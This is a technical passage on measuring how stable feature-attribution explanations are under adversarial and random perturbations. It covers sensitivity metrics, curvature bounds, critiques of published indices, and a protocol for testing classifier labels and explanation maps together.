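L(x) = max ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here I is the explanation map. For data where small continuous changes make no sense, a weaker version compares x only with nearby real records.

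Maximum sensitivity leaves out the division:

S(x) = max ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖, over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

For a test with a fixed budget, the largest change in the explanation is usually a better measure than the Lipschitz estimate, because it shows how much an attacker could achieve within that budget. The Lipschitz estimate divides the change by the size of the step, so changes too small to matter can dominate it. A map that moves by 0.01 after a step of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while one that moves by 0.28 after a step of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.56. In a ReLU network, the gradient map jumps between linear pieces, so the ratio can become enormous for an input close to a jump.

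Both formulas take a maximum, but most studies do little to search for it. *VARSHAP* (2025) used ten samples for each estimate, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* used 50. Huang and colleagues compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm and showed that random sampling can miss nearly all of the possible change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a proper search, but allowed 40 evaluations for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the other existing methods. This favours LIME because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum.

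An average over the neighbourhood is more informative than the maximum if the concern is ordinary noise, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives an averaged measure. Readers can't tell from a measure's name which version a paper uses. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) found no agreed terminology, and warned that these measures assume a smooth model and can be problematic for other models.

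Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed measures based on percentage changes. Relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(I(x) − I(x′)) / I(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

where the divisions by I(x) and x are feature by feature, and x′ must have the same predicted class as x. Relative output stability replaces the lower part with max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min), where h(x) is the list of raw class scores, and a third version uses the network's internal activations. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations.

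Percentage changes make explainers with different scales comparable, but they give great weight to unimportant features. Swapping the first and third scores in the example changes them by 50% and 100%, which gives a numerator of 1.12. Changing only the last score, from 0.04 to 0.12, gives a numerator of 2. The percentage change is undefined when the original score is zero, and ε_min doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the division by the overall size of the change in input or output.

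Attacks designed to keep the output constant may hardly move the raw scores. If so, the denominator of relative output stability equals ε_min, and the result depends mostly on that arbitrary setting. For the swap above, relative output stability is 112 when ε_min = 0.01 and 1,120 when ε_min = 0.001.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on credit, bail and income data, using 50 random perturbations for each of 100 records. When they divided the change in the explanation by the change in activations or output, SmoothGrad was the most stable method, by an average of 12.7%. This result may not hold for an attack, because the perturbations were random.

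### The Explainability Stability Index

Rajhans and Khawarev wanted a single number for explanations to set beside their Robustness Index, the average accuracy over a range of budgets. They let D(ε) be the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at budget ε, and defined

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

The index is meant to run from 0 for unstable explanations to 1 for stable ones, but the formula divides the drift D by its final value, which removes all information about the size of the drift. If the drift grows linearly, with D(ε) = mε, then D(ε)/D(ε_max) = ε/ε_max, which averages one half, so the index is 0.5 for every m. With linear drift, a model whose SHAP values drift by 0.001 therefore gets the same score as one whose values drift by 10. If the values never move, the index is undefined because the ratio is 0/0.

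The index measures where drift occurs as ε increases. Drift proportional to ε², which occurs mostly at larger ε, scores 0.67, and drift proportional to √ε scores 0.33. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index captures the shape of the curve and not its height, and advise against using it to compare magnitudes across models. Yet they suggest it as a criterion for choosing between models, and in their abstract they cite XGBoost's values of 0.06 to 0.16 as evidence of "substantial attribution drift", although those values would be the same if the drift were a thousand times smaller.

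They reported these results for random forests and XGBoost:

| Data | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack | Seeds in which the forest scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 4 of 5 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 5 of 5 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 | 3 of 5 |
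| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 | 4 of 5 |

The lowest value, 0.056, is the minimum the test could produce. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten equally spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30 and approximated the integral with straight lines between them. If the drift reaches its full size at the first non-zero budget and stays there, the index is 1/18, or 0.056. So on the encrypted traffic, ZOO moved XGBoost's SHAP values about as far at 0.033 standard deviations as at 0.30. The test should therefore have included much smaller budgets, but this result does not show whether the values moved far.

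Under Square Attack the order on that dataset reverses, and XGBoost appears more stable. The researchers rightly call this an artefact of the normalisation, because XGBoost's drift was about ten times as large (0.063 to 0.101 per feature, against 0.008 to 0.010) but grew more gradually. However, the same normalisation produced every other number in the table, so the other rows don't show that XGBoost's explanations are less stable either.

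The tenfold difference also does not show which model's explanations drifted more, because the SHAP values for XGBoost were in log-odds and those for the forest were in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds is a change of about 0.025 in probability when the probability is 50%, and about 0.001 when it is 99%. On a common scale, XGBoost's drift could have been larger or smaller than the forest's, depending on how confident XGBoost was.

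Neither ZOO nor Square Attack tries to change the explanation, so the measured drift could be far below the worst case. The average also covers all test inputs, including those whose predicted label changed. The forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell to nearly zero under Square Attack at budgets above 0.167, so there the index mostly describes explanations of wrong predictions.

Dividing the drift by the average absolute SHAP value on unperturbed inputs, instead of by the final drift, would fix the main problem. The result would still have no units, but it would show how large the drift is. A result of 0.02 would mean that SHAP values moved by 2% of their usual magnitude, and 1.5 would mean that they moved by 150%.

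### When a changed explanation is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one input, and does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. If the two maps differ, the network behaves differently at the two points. They conclude that their attacks show that the interpretations are fragile, but not that the interpretation methods are broken.

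A score with two inputs makes the point concrete:

S(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

At (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only x₁ affects the score. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). A perturbation of 0.01 reduces the cosine similarity between the two gradients to 0, even though both maps are accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found perturbed points that kept their class while the network's internal activations for them came to resemble those for the other class. An explanation that stayed the same for these points would not reflect that change. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove a compatible result, that an explanation's robustness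 depends on the model's robustness.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the method's faults from the network's. They argue that a fair test should compare only inputs that the network itself treats as similar, and they call x′ similar to x if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ

where F_y is the raw score of the predicted class and δ is now a limit on the change in that score. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average ℓ2 distance between the map of x and the maps of such inputs. To produce them, they trained a separate image generator for each test image, on about 1,500 copies of it. This took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

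Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with networks trained for one or two passes over the data. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the briefly trained one, whereas the new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both. They take this as evidence that the new measure reflects the explanation method and not the network.

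The consistency is encouraging, but a measure that ignored the network would be just as consistent. The limit on the output is also loose. The generated images shown use δ = 5, and a drop of 5 in one raw score, with the others fixed, divides the odds of that class by about 148. More fundamentally, similar outputs don't imply similar reasons. In the max example the two scores are identical, so the pair passes the output condition for any δ, but the gradient still changes completely because of the model itself.

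In practice, the generator also replaces the explicit distance limit ρ, and the measure is an average, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do within a stated budget. A tester can still use the idea by keeping the usual budget and adding a limit on the change in the raw score.

### Why stability needs a test of faithfulness beside it

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, showed that if sensitivity is the only criterion, the best possible explanation is a constant map, which stays the same whatever the input and tells the user nothing. They therefore paired sensitivity with a measure of error, infidelity:

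infidelity = E[(u·I(x) − (f(x) − f(x − u)))²]

Here f is the classifier's output and u is a random change subtracted from the input. The map predicts how much the output will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. If f = 3x₁ + x₂ and u removes one feature at a time from the point (1, 1), the output falls by 3 or by 1. The map (3, 1) is perfectly stable and predicts both falls correctly, so its infidelity is 0. The constant map (2, 2) is also perfectly stable, but its predictions are wrong by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1.

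Real methods show a milder version of the same problem. To measure fidelity, Kiourti and colleagues replaced random sets of pixels with a baseline and correlated the fall in output with each set's total score. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had low stability and higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a general trade-off between stability and fidelity.

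Yeh and colleagues had already argued that making explanations more stable need not make them less faithful, since the right amount of smoothing can improve both sensitivity and infidelity. Tan and Tian argue that a robust model gives robust explanations with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, they prove that smoothing with a kernel makes explanations strictly more robust, but they describe a loss of faithfulness in return. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), the smoothing method MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on standard measures, but raised it significantly on "robust" measures introduced in the same paper. The standard measures are the stronger evidence here, because a smoothing method should do well on measures designed with robustness in mind.

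*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. That may hold for methods that already depend closely on the model, but it can't hold in general, because the constant map is robust whatever the model does. *φ-Table* (2025) also notes that smoothing or robust training can reduce sensitivity without preserving faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes another approach, for models that explain themselves in words, in which the explanation and the label should become unstable at similar noise levels. By that standard, an explanation that stays fixed while most of the labels flip is a bad sign.

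The most informative procedure is to test the faithfulness of the maps at both x and x + δ. One common method, deletion, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls. If both maps do well, the model probably relies on different features at the two points. If only the map at x + δ does badly, the attack has produced a misleading explanation. If both do badly, the change between them hardly matters.

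In the max example, the gradient fails this test at both points. At (0.51, 0.50), it gives x₁ all the credit, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the score only to 0.50. The exact Shapley values, with zero as the reference, are (0.26, 0.25) before the perturbation and (0.25, 0.26) after it. They barely change, and they reflect that either feature alone can keep the score high. The gradient correctly described the slope but was a poor guide to what the score depended on, so a better explanation method would have removed the instability here without hiding anything.

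Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting any disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that testers should also justify their choice by what the explanation is for, including any rules about what it must disclose. Its example is a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice, which tells people why a lender turned them down. For such a notice, a perturbation matters a great deal if it replaces one of the listed reasons, but not at all if it only reorders the features below them.

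## Why accuracy and explanations degrade at different rates

As the perturbation budget grows, either a classifier's labels or its explanation maps can fail first. A label flips when the perturbation reduces the margin to zero, which depends on how large the margin is and how steeply it falls. A gradient map measures that steepness, so it changes only if the steepness varies between points, which depends on curvature. A classifier can have a wide margin and high curvature, or a thin margin and no curvature.

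### Margin, slope and curvature

Take an input that the classifier gets right, and let m(x) be its margin. For a small perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can lower the right-hand side by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, as in the 100-weight linear classifier. To first order, the label therefore flips when

ε ‖∇m(x)‖₁ > m(x)

Under an ℓ2 budget, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the ℓ1 norm.

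The gradient map is g(x) = ∇S(x), where S is the score of the predicted class. It changes by

g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which feature i's importance changes as feature j moves. The margin does not appear in this formula. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest possible change is ε|λ|, where λ is the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value, and as a share of the map's length it is ε|λ|/‖g‖₂.

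Suppose a two-class model uses a single score as its margin, and at some input the score is 1, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 10. Flipping the label takes a perturbation of size about 1, but one of size 0.05 can change the explanation map by half its length. If the curvature is only 0.1, changing the map that much takes a perturbation of size 5, so the label flips first.

A smaller slope makes the label harder to flip but the explanation map easier to change. If the slope halves while the margin and curvature stay the same, flipping the label takes a perturbation twice as large, but changing the map by a given proportion takes one only half as large. When the score is nearly flat, a little curvature is enough to turn the gradient in a new direction.

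These are first-order estimates, and curvature can also affect the label. If the score bends steadily downwards, the margin loses up to a further ½|λ|ε². In the example with a curvature of 10, the label could then flip at 0.36 instead of 1. The two failures separate most when the bends are sharp but short, as in

S(x) = 1 + x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂)

with the rival class fixed at 0. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1). Raising x₂ by 0.0016 changes the gradient to (1, 0) and the score only to 1.001. Flipping the label takes a budget of almost 1. The first-order formula gives 0.5, because it treats the ripple's slope at (0, 0) as if it continued indefinitely.

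If labels and explanation maps depend on different properties, it should be possible to change the stability of explanations without changing robust accuracy. Chen, Huang and Pang (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, did this with image classifiers. They designed a training method that alters how the explanation responds to changes in the input. It affected explanation robustness but not classification robustness.

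### Labels fail, the gradient map stays the same

A linear classifier has scores S_c(x) = w_c·x + b_c, so the gradient for class c is w_c at every input and the Hessian is zero. Perturbations can therefore flip labels but cannot change the gradient map for a given class. The displayed map may still change if the software switches to explaining the newly predicted class.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave an example that shows this extreme very clearly. Each image has d pixels and contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. Their linear classifier ignores the line's direction and uses only the total brightness:

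f(x) = (Σ x_i)/√d − 1

The classifier labels every image correctly. With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, the margin is 0.1 for every image and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 5, so every label flips at the same ℓ∞ budget, 0.1/5 = 0.02. Accuracy falls from 100% just below that budget to 0% just above it, while each pixel's score in the gradient map stays at 0.2. The map is accurate as well as stable, because the classifier weighs all pixels equally.

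Gradient × input can change even in a linear model, which has no curvature, because it multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. Dombrowski and colleagues note that in a linear model this product is each pixel's exact contribution to the prediction. With weights (2, 1), for example, the input (0.10, 0.25) has contributions of 0.20 and 0.25. A perturbation of (0.02, −0.04) changes them to 0.24 and 0.21, which reverses their ranking but leaves the score at 0.45. Integrated gradients also multiply by each feature's difference from a baseline, which is why the one-layer stability bound that Bhusal and colleagues derived for them includes slope as well as curvature.

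A deep network's explanations can also become almost perfectly stable when it loses its ability to classify. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) measures sensitivity as the distance an attack can move a gradient map scaled to unit length, so the largest possible value is 2. An ordinary ResNet-50 on the ten classes of ImageNette had a clean accuracy of 77% and a sensitivity of 0.61. Replacing its ReLUs with a smoother function after training reduced the sensitivity to 0.00, but it also reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

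### The map fails, the label stays the same

For the opposite extreme, add 10 to the earlier max example, so that the predicted class has the score

S(x₁, x₂) = 10 + max(x₁, x₂)

and fix the rival class at 0. At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 11 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 11 and the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 has swapped the explanation completely without affecting the prediction.

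The constant 10 widens the margin, but its derivative is zero, so it makes the label harder to flip without making the explanation more stable. Flipping the label takes a budget of 11, and is impossible if the features can't be negative. Any budget above 0.005 can swap the explanation, because the attacker can lower x₁ and raise x₂ at the same time.

The Hessian in this example is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂, where it doesn't exist, so the formula Hδ predicts no change. ReLU networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because their scores are made of linear pieces joined at folds, with all the curvature at the folds.

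When an input lies next to a fold, a smaller perturbation budget ε reduces the change in the score but not the jump in the gradient. Sarpong and Commey state as a general result that the output changes at most in proportion to ε, while the explanation map changes by at least some amount C. They add that C can be arbitrarily large, which can't be true of a given ReLU network because it has finitely many linear pieces, and so a largest difference between any two of its gradients.

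Rounding off the fold makes the curvature finite. Since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), replacing the ReLU with softplus gives

S_β(x₁, x₂) = 10 + (1/β) ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Largest eigenvalue of H at the fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 5 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 50 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 500 |

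If the function bends gently, the gradient gives both features nearly equal credit, and the perturbation barely changes the credit. If it bends sharply, the perturbation moves almost all the credit from one feature to the other, as in the original function.

### Dombrowski's curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this relationship. The inputs for which the predicted class has the same output as at p form a surface, and the gradient at each point on the surface is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as the input moves along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved.

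Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, and let p₀ be another input on the surface. The theorem is

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |κ| × D(p, p₀) ≤ βC × D(p, p₀)

Here κ is the strongest curvature of the surface near p, D(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs p and p₀, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus with parameter β, that the part of the surface near p is connected, and that the gradient's length is at least some positive number c there.

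The proof has three main steps:

1. The slope of softplus is at most 1, and its second derivative is at most proportional to β. The network's Hessian is therefore no larger than β times a constant built from the weights.
2. Dividing the Hessian by the gradient's length gives the curvature of the surface. The length is at least c, so the curvature is also limited.
3. Each short step along the surface turns the unit gradient by at most the curvature times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives the theorem.

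The division in the second step again shows how a gentle slope makes a gradient map easier to turn.

In the smoothed max example with β = 10, the first bound is 0.100 and the unit gradient moves by 0.0998. With β = 1,000, the unit gradient moves by 1.41, but the bound is about 13, which is useless because two unit vectors can't be more than 2 apart.

For the original ReLU network, β is infinite and so is the second bound. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so low curvature guarantees a stable map but high curvature doesn't prove that the map is unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues call large curvature "one important culprit", based mainly on experiments in which smoothing made the maps harder to manipulate.

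A stated perturbation budget can't directly replace D in the formula, because D is measured along the surface. In the max example, the inputs are 0.014 apart in a straight line but 0.02 apart along the surface, which turns a corner between them. The difference could be much greater on a heavily folded surface. The theorem excludes attacks that keep the class but change the score, and it covers only the normalised gradient map.

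### Do the two attacks push in the same direction?

Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether an attacker can change the explanation without also changing the prediction. They started with a one-layer model, S = q(w·x), where q is a curved function such as the logistic curve. Its first and second derivatives are

∇S = q′(w·x) w  and  H = q″(w·x) w wᵀ

Moving along w changes both the score and the gradient fastest. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacks on the score and on the explanation map both use the direction sign(w) or its opposite, so the attacker can't change the map without changing the score.

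For δ = ε sign(w), the gradient's relative change is

ε ‖w‖₁ q″(w·x) / q′(w·x)

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that this grows with the number of features, d. Training usually keeps the Euclidean length of w roughly fixed, but its ℓ1 norm can still increase with d. If w has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, the ℓ1 norm is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. The researchers say this agrees with their finding that ImageNet maps are easier to disturb, but the evidence is weak because they used a different network for each dataset.

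Dimension also doesn't explain why the label and the map fail at different points. The attack's effect on the score contains the same factor, ‖w‖₁, so adding features makes both more vulnerable.

A more basic limitation of the one-layer model is that every feature's importance score changes by the same proportion. If the scores are then scaled to add up to 1, as they are in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the map stays the same. To rearrange a map, an attacker needs at least two parts of the model that respond to different directions, like the two inputs in the max example.

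Their two-layer model has such parts. It adds up hidden units, S = Σ v_j q(w_j·x), whose weight vectors w_j are at right angles to each other. The gradient is a mixture of all of these vectors:

∇S = Σ v_j q′(w_j·x) w_j

The direction that changes the gradient fastest, however, is the weight vector of a single unit, the one with the largest |v_j q″(w_j·x)| ‖w_j‖². If h units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between this direction and the gradient has cosine 1/√h, which gives 60° for 4 units and 84° for 100. Ghorbani and colleagues write that the two directions are parallel only if q′ = q″. That condition isn't sufficient, because the gradient would still be a mixture of weight vectors unless only one unit contributed to it.

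Ghorbani and colleagues then measured the angle between the two directions in a deeper network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using softplus so that second derivatives existed. The axis of their histogram runs from about 30° to 150°. For influence functions, measured on 200 flower images, the axis runs from about 75° to 105°. They conclude that the two directions are generally orthogonal.

That conclusion is too strong for the feature-importance maps. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within 3° of a right angle, so angles spread over tens of degrees mean the directions often have a good deal in common. The attack doesn't require a right angle, though. If the angle is θ, an attacker who leaves the score unchanged to first order can still achieve at least sin θ times the largest possible change in the gradient, which is 87% of the maximum at 60° and 50% at 30°.

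*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes a prediction attack as pushing an image across the decision boundary, and an explanation attack as moving it along the boundary's contour within the same class. An explanation attack doesn't have to follow a contour exactly, though. When the margin is wide, the score can fall a long way without changing the predicted class.

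The result also depends on which output the map explains. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) studied the classification loss of ReLU networks instead of the raw score. It proved that when confidence is high and there are many classes, the Hessian has rank one and its eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. A small step can then change the gradient's length but not its direction, so a normalised map would stay almost the same until the input crossed into another linear region of the network.

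This could be a problem for attacks on maps of log-probabilities. Mehrpanah and colleagues use these maps to connect the stability of explanations with research on how networks train. The second derivatives of log-probabilities are non-zero even in a ReLU network, so the attack doesn't need a softplus copy. But if the network is very confident, those derivatives may contain little information about how to change the map's direction, and the search could still stall.

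### Why random noise disturbs maps more than labels

The same formulas help explain why random noise can alter many explanation maps but few labels. Noise rarely flips a label because little of it points towards the class boundary.

A gradient map, by contrast, responds to noise in every direction in which the score curves. Random noise of length r typically changes the gradient by

r √(Σ λ_i²) / √d

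where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of H. Suppose k eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero. Noise then achieves √(k/d) of the worst possible change. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% if the score curves in one direction and 50% if it curves in 768. Curvature in many directions would therefore account for the result on ImageNet in which random noise left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place.

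### The attack's objective

A prediction attack perturbs the input by δ in the direction that lowers the margin. This also changes the explanation map by Hδ, but only as a side effect.

In the max example, the gradient of the margin at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0), so FGSM lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. With a budget of 0.008, it reaches (0.992, 0.99), where the explanation is still (1, 0). An explanation attack with the same budget can also raise x₂, reaching (0.992, 0.998), where the explanation changes to (0, 1). A tester who ran only the prediction attack would report that the explanation did not change.

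Judging accuracy from an explanation attack is just as misleading, because the attack has to keep the predicted class the same and so doesn't measure how small a perturbation could change it. To compare how accuracy and explanations fail at a given perturbation size, the tester has to run a separate attack on each.

### Thresholds and averages

Some of the difference between the two curves comes from how testers calculate them. Each input has a smallest perturbation that flips its label, and the accuracy curve falls whenever the budget passes one of these thresholds. The curve declines gradually if the thresholds are far apart, but stays level and then drops suddenly if they are close together, as they are for the brightness classifier.

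Map similarity usually changes gradually, and the tester averages it over the inputs. A single gradient can jump at a fold, but a deep network has many folds, and each may change only part of the map. The average can therefore start to fall at budgets far too small to flip any label.

For example, suppose every label flips somewhere between 3 and 5 brightness steps, while the cosine similarity of every map falls by 0.1 per step. At 2 steps, accuracy is unchanged and similarity is 0.8, so the explanations seem to fail first. At 5 steps, accuracy is zero and similarity is still 0.5, so the explanations seem more robust.

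If the tester instead counts a map as failed once its similarity drops below 0.65, every map fails at 3.5 steps. The gradual curve becomes a sudden drop, although the maps are the same. A count of wrong labels and an average of map similarities can't show whether labels or maps fail faster unless the tester also decides how much change in a map is as serious as a wrong label.

### Averaged and coarse explanations

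Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, so a jump in the gradient near the input may affect only a small part of the average. Whether this helps depends on the path. In the max example with a baseline of (0, 0), the path to (1.00, 0.99) lies entirely on one side of the fold and the path to (0.99, 1.00) entirely on the other. The integrated gradients change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), so averaging does not make the explanation more stable. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), almost all of both paths lies on the same side, so the integrated gradients change only from (0.02, 0.48) to (0, 0.50).

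A recent variant of the method suggests that much more stable averages are possible. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) attacked explanations with projected gradient ascent at a radius of 0.1 while holding the predicted class fixed. The procedure shrank any final perturbation that changed the class until it no longer did. On ImageNet, the new method was on average about 90 times as stable as the next best. On two measures, its maps changed less under attack than every other method's did under random perturbations. An improvement this large should also be accompanied by a test of faithfulness.

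SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points around the input. In the max example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a map of about (0.53, 0.47), which the perturbation changes only to about (0.47, 0.53). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 rarely reaches the fold, so the map still changes from almost (1, 0) to almost (0, 1). SmoothGrad therefore stabilizes the map only if the noise is wide compared with the distance to the fold.

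Coarse maps can hide changes within a cell. If x₁ and x₂ were neighbouring pixels in the same cell of a Grad-CAM grid, a swap between them would not change the cell's total, but the swap would be visible if they were in different cells.

Grad-CAM may also depend less on curvature. In a ResNet, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so the raw class score is a linear function of the final feature maps, and Grad-CAM's weights for them are constant. The heat map changes only because the feature maps change, and to first order that change depends on their slope. In VGG-16, several layers with ReLUs follow the last convolutional layer, so the weights can change too.

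### Explanations that remove features

SHAP, RISE and similar methods remove features and record how the output changes. Their importance scores are combinations of ordinary predictions, so if every prediction changes only slightly, the scores can't change much either. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ L × h × ‖x − x′‖₂

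where φ(x) is the list of importance scores and L is the model's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep the model can be anywhere. The factor h is 2√d for Shapley values and √d for RISE, where d is the number of features. As Lin and colleagues point out, the corresponding guarantee for gradient maps depends on the Lipschitz constant of the model's gradient, which limits curvature.

For 10 + max(x₁, x₂), with zero as the reference value, the Shapley values change from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), a distance of 0.014, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.04. The gradient map moves by 1.41, a hundred times as far. The stability of removal-based maps therefore depends on the function's slope, as the label's stability does, although the label is also protected by its margin.

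The limit is often loose. For example, 2√d is about 776 when each feature is a single pixel value in a 224 × 224 colour image. The limit is also guaranteed only when the software computes the importance scores exactly, whereas KernelSHAP estimates them from samples.

The limit also depends on how a method fills in missing features. The limit above applies if the method uses fixed values or draws them from the data without regard to the known features. If it draws values that are realistic given the known features, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M is an upper bound on how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features, M is 0 if they are independent and about 5 if their correlation is 0.99. With outputs between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10 to L.

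The theorem does not cover decision trees because their output jumps at each threshold and so has no finite L. SHAP values for a tree can therefore jump too. This is consistent with the XGBoost result on encrypted traffic, where the explanations changed about as much at the smallest perturbation budget as at the largest.

### Attention maps

Some explanations of transformers use the network's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. A softmax function usually normalises these weights to sum to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of attention maps depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, and not on the curvature that determines the stability of gradient maps.

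With four image patches, an attack that moves all the weight from one patch to another changes the map by a distance of 1.41. If each weight has to stay near 0.25, the map can change only a little. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that raising the lowest entropy the layer can reach reduces the greatest possible change. But their definition of that change doesn't limit the size of the input perturbation, so an attack is still needed to find the perturbation size required to move the weights.

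## Running both tests on one model and reading the results

To find out whether labels or explanations fail first, a tester has to run both attacks on the same inputs, with the same norm and budgets. Published studies rarely do this, and most run only one of the attacks.

### A protocol for the joint test

1. Choose the norm, budgets, explanation method and similarity measure in advance. Include some budgets too small to change many labels and one large enough to bring accuracy to zero.
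2. Draw one random sample of inputs and use it throughout. Record clean accuracy, and compute each explanation map twice with different random seeds.
3. At each budget, add random noise of ±ε several times and compare the maps with the originals.
4. At each budget, run the prediction attack. Record which labels change, and compare the maps for the originally predicted class.
5. At each budget, run the explanation attack with the predicted class held fixed. Record the similarity of the maps and the change in confidence.
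6. Save the results for every input as well as the averages.

Rajhans and Khawarev measured accuracy on 300 records and SHAP drift on a separate 256. Their averages describe the same kind of data, but they can't show whether the records with unstable explanations also had predicted labels that were easy to change.

The table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like for 100 images that a classifier gets right. With no perturbation, the similarity is between two runs with different seeds.

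| Budget | Labels kept under prediction attack | Similarity, random noise | Similarity, prediction attack (all inputs) | Similarity, prediction attack (label kept) | Similarity, explanation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1/255 | 75 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2/255 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, the prediction attack leaves three quarters of the labels unchanged. Random noise barely changes the explanation maps, but the explanation attack lowers map similarity to 0.62.

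The tester can also use the columns to check the explanation attack. That attack could have produced any random noise that leaves the class unchanged, or any perturbation from a prediction attack that failed to flip the label. If either one changes an input's map more than the explanation attack does, the explanation attack did not find the strongest perturbation, and the tester should use the lower similarity for that input. This check requires the same budget in every column. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* meets this requirement by testing random and optimised perturbations at the same radius.

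### Inputs that keep their labels and inputs that don't

At 2/255 in the table, 40 of the 100 inputs keep their labels, with a mean similarity of 0.8. The other 60 flip, with a mean similarity of 0.3. The mean over all the inputs is

0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.5

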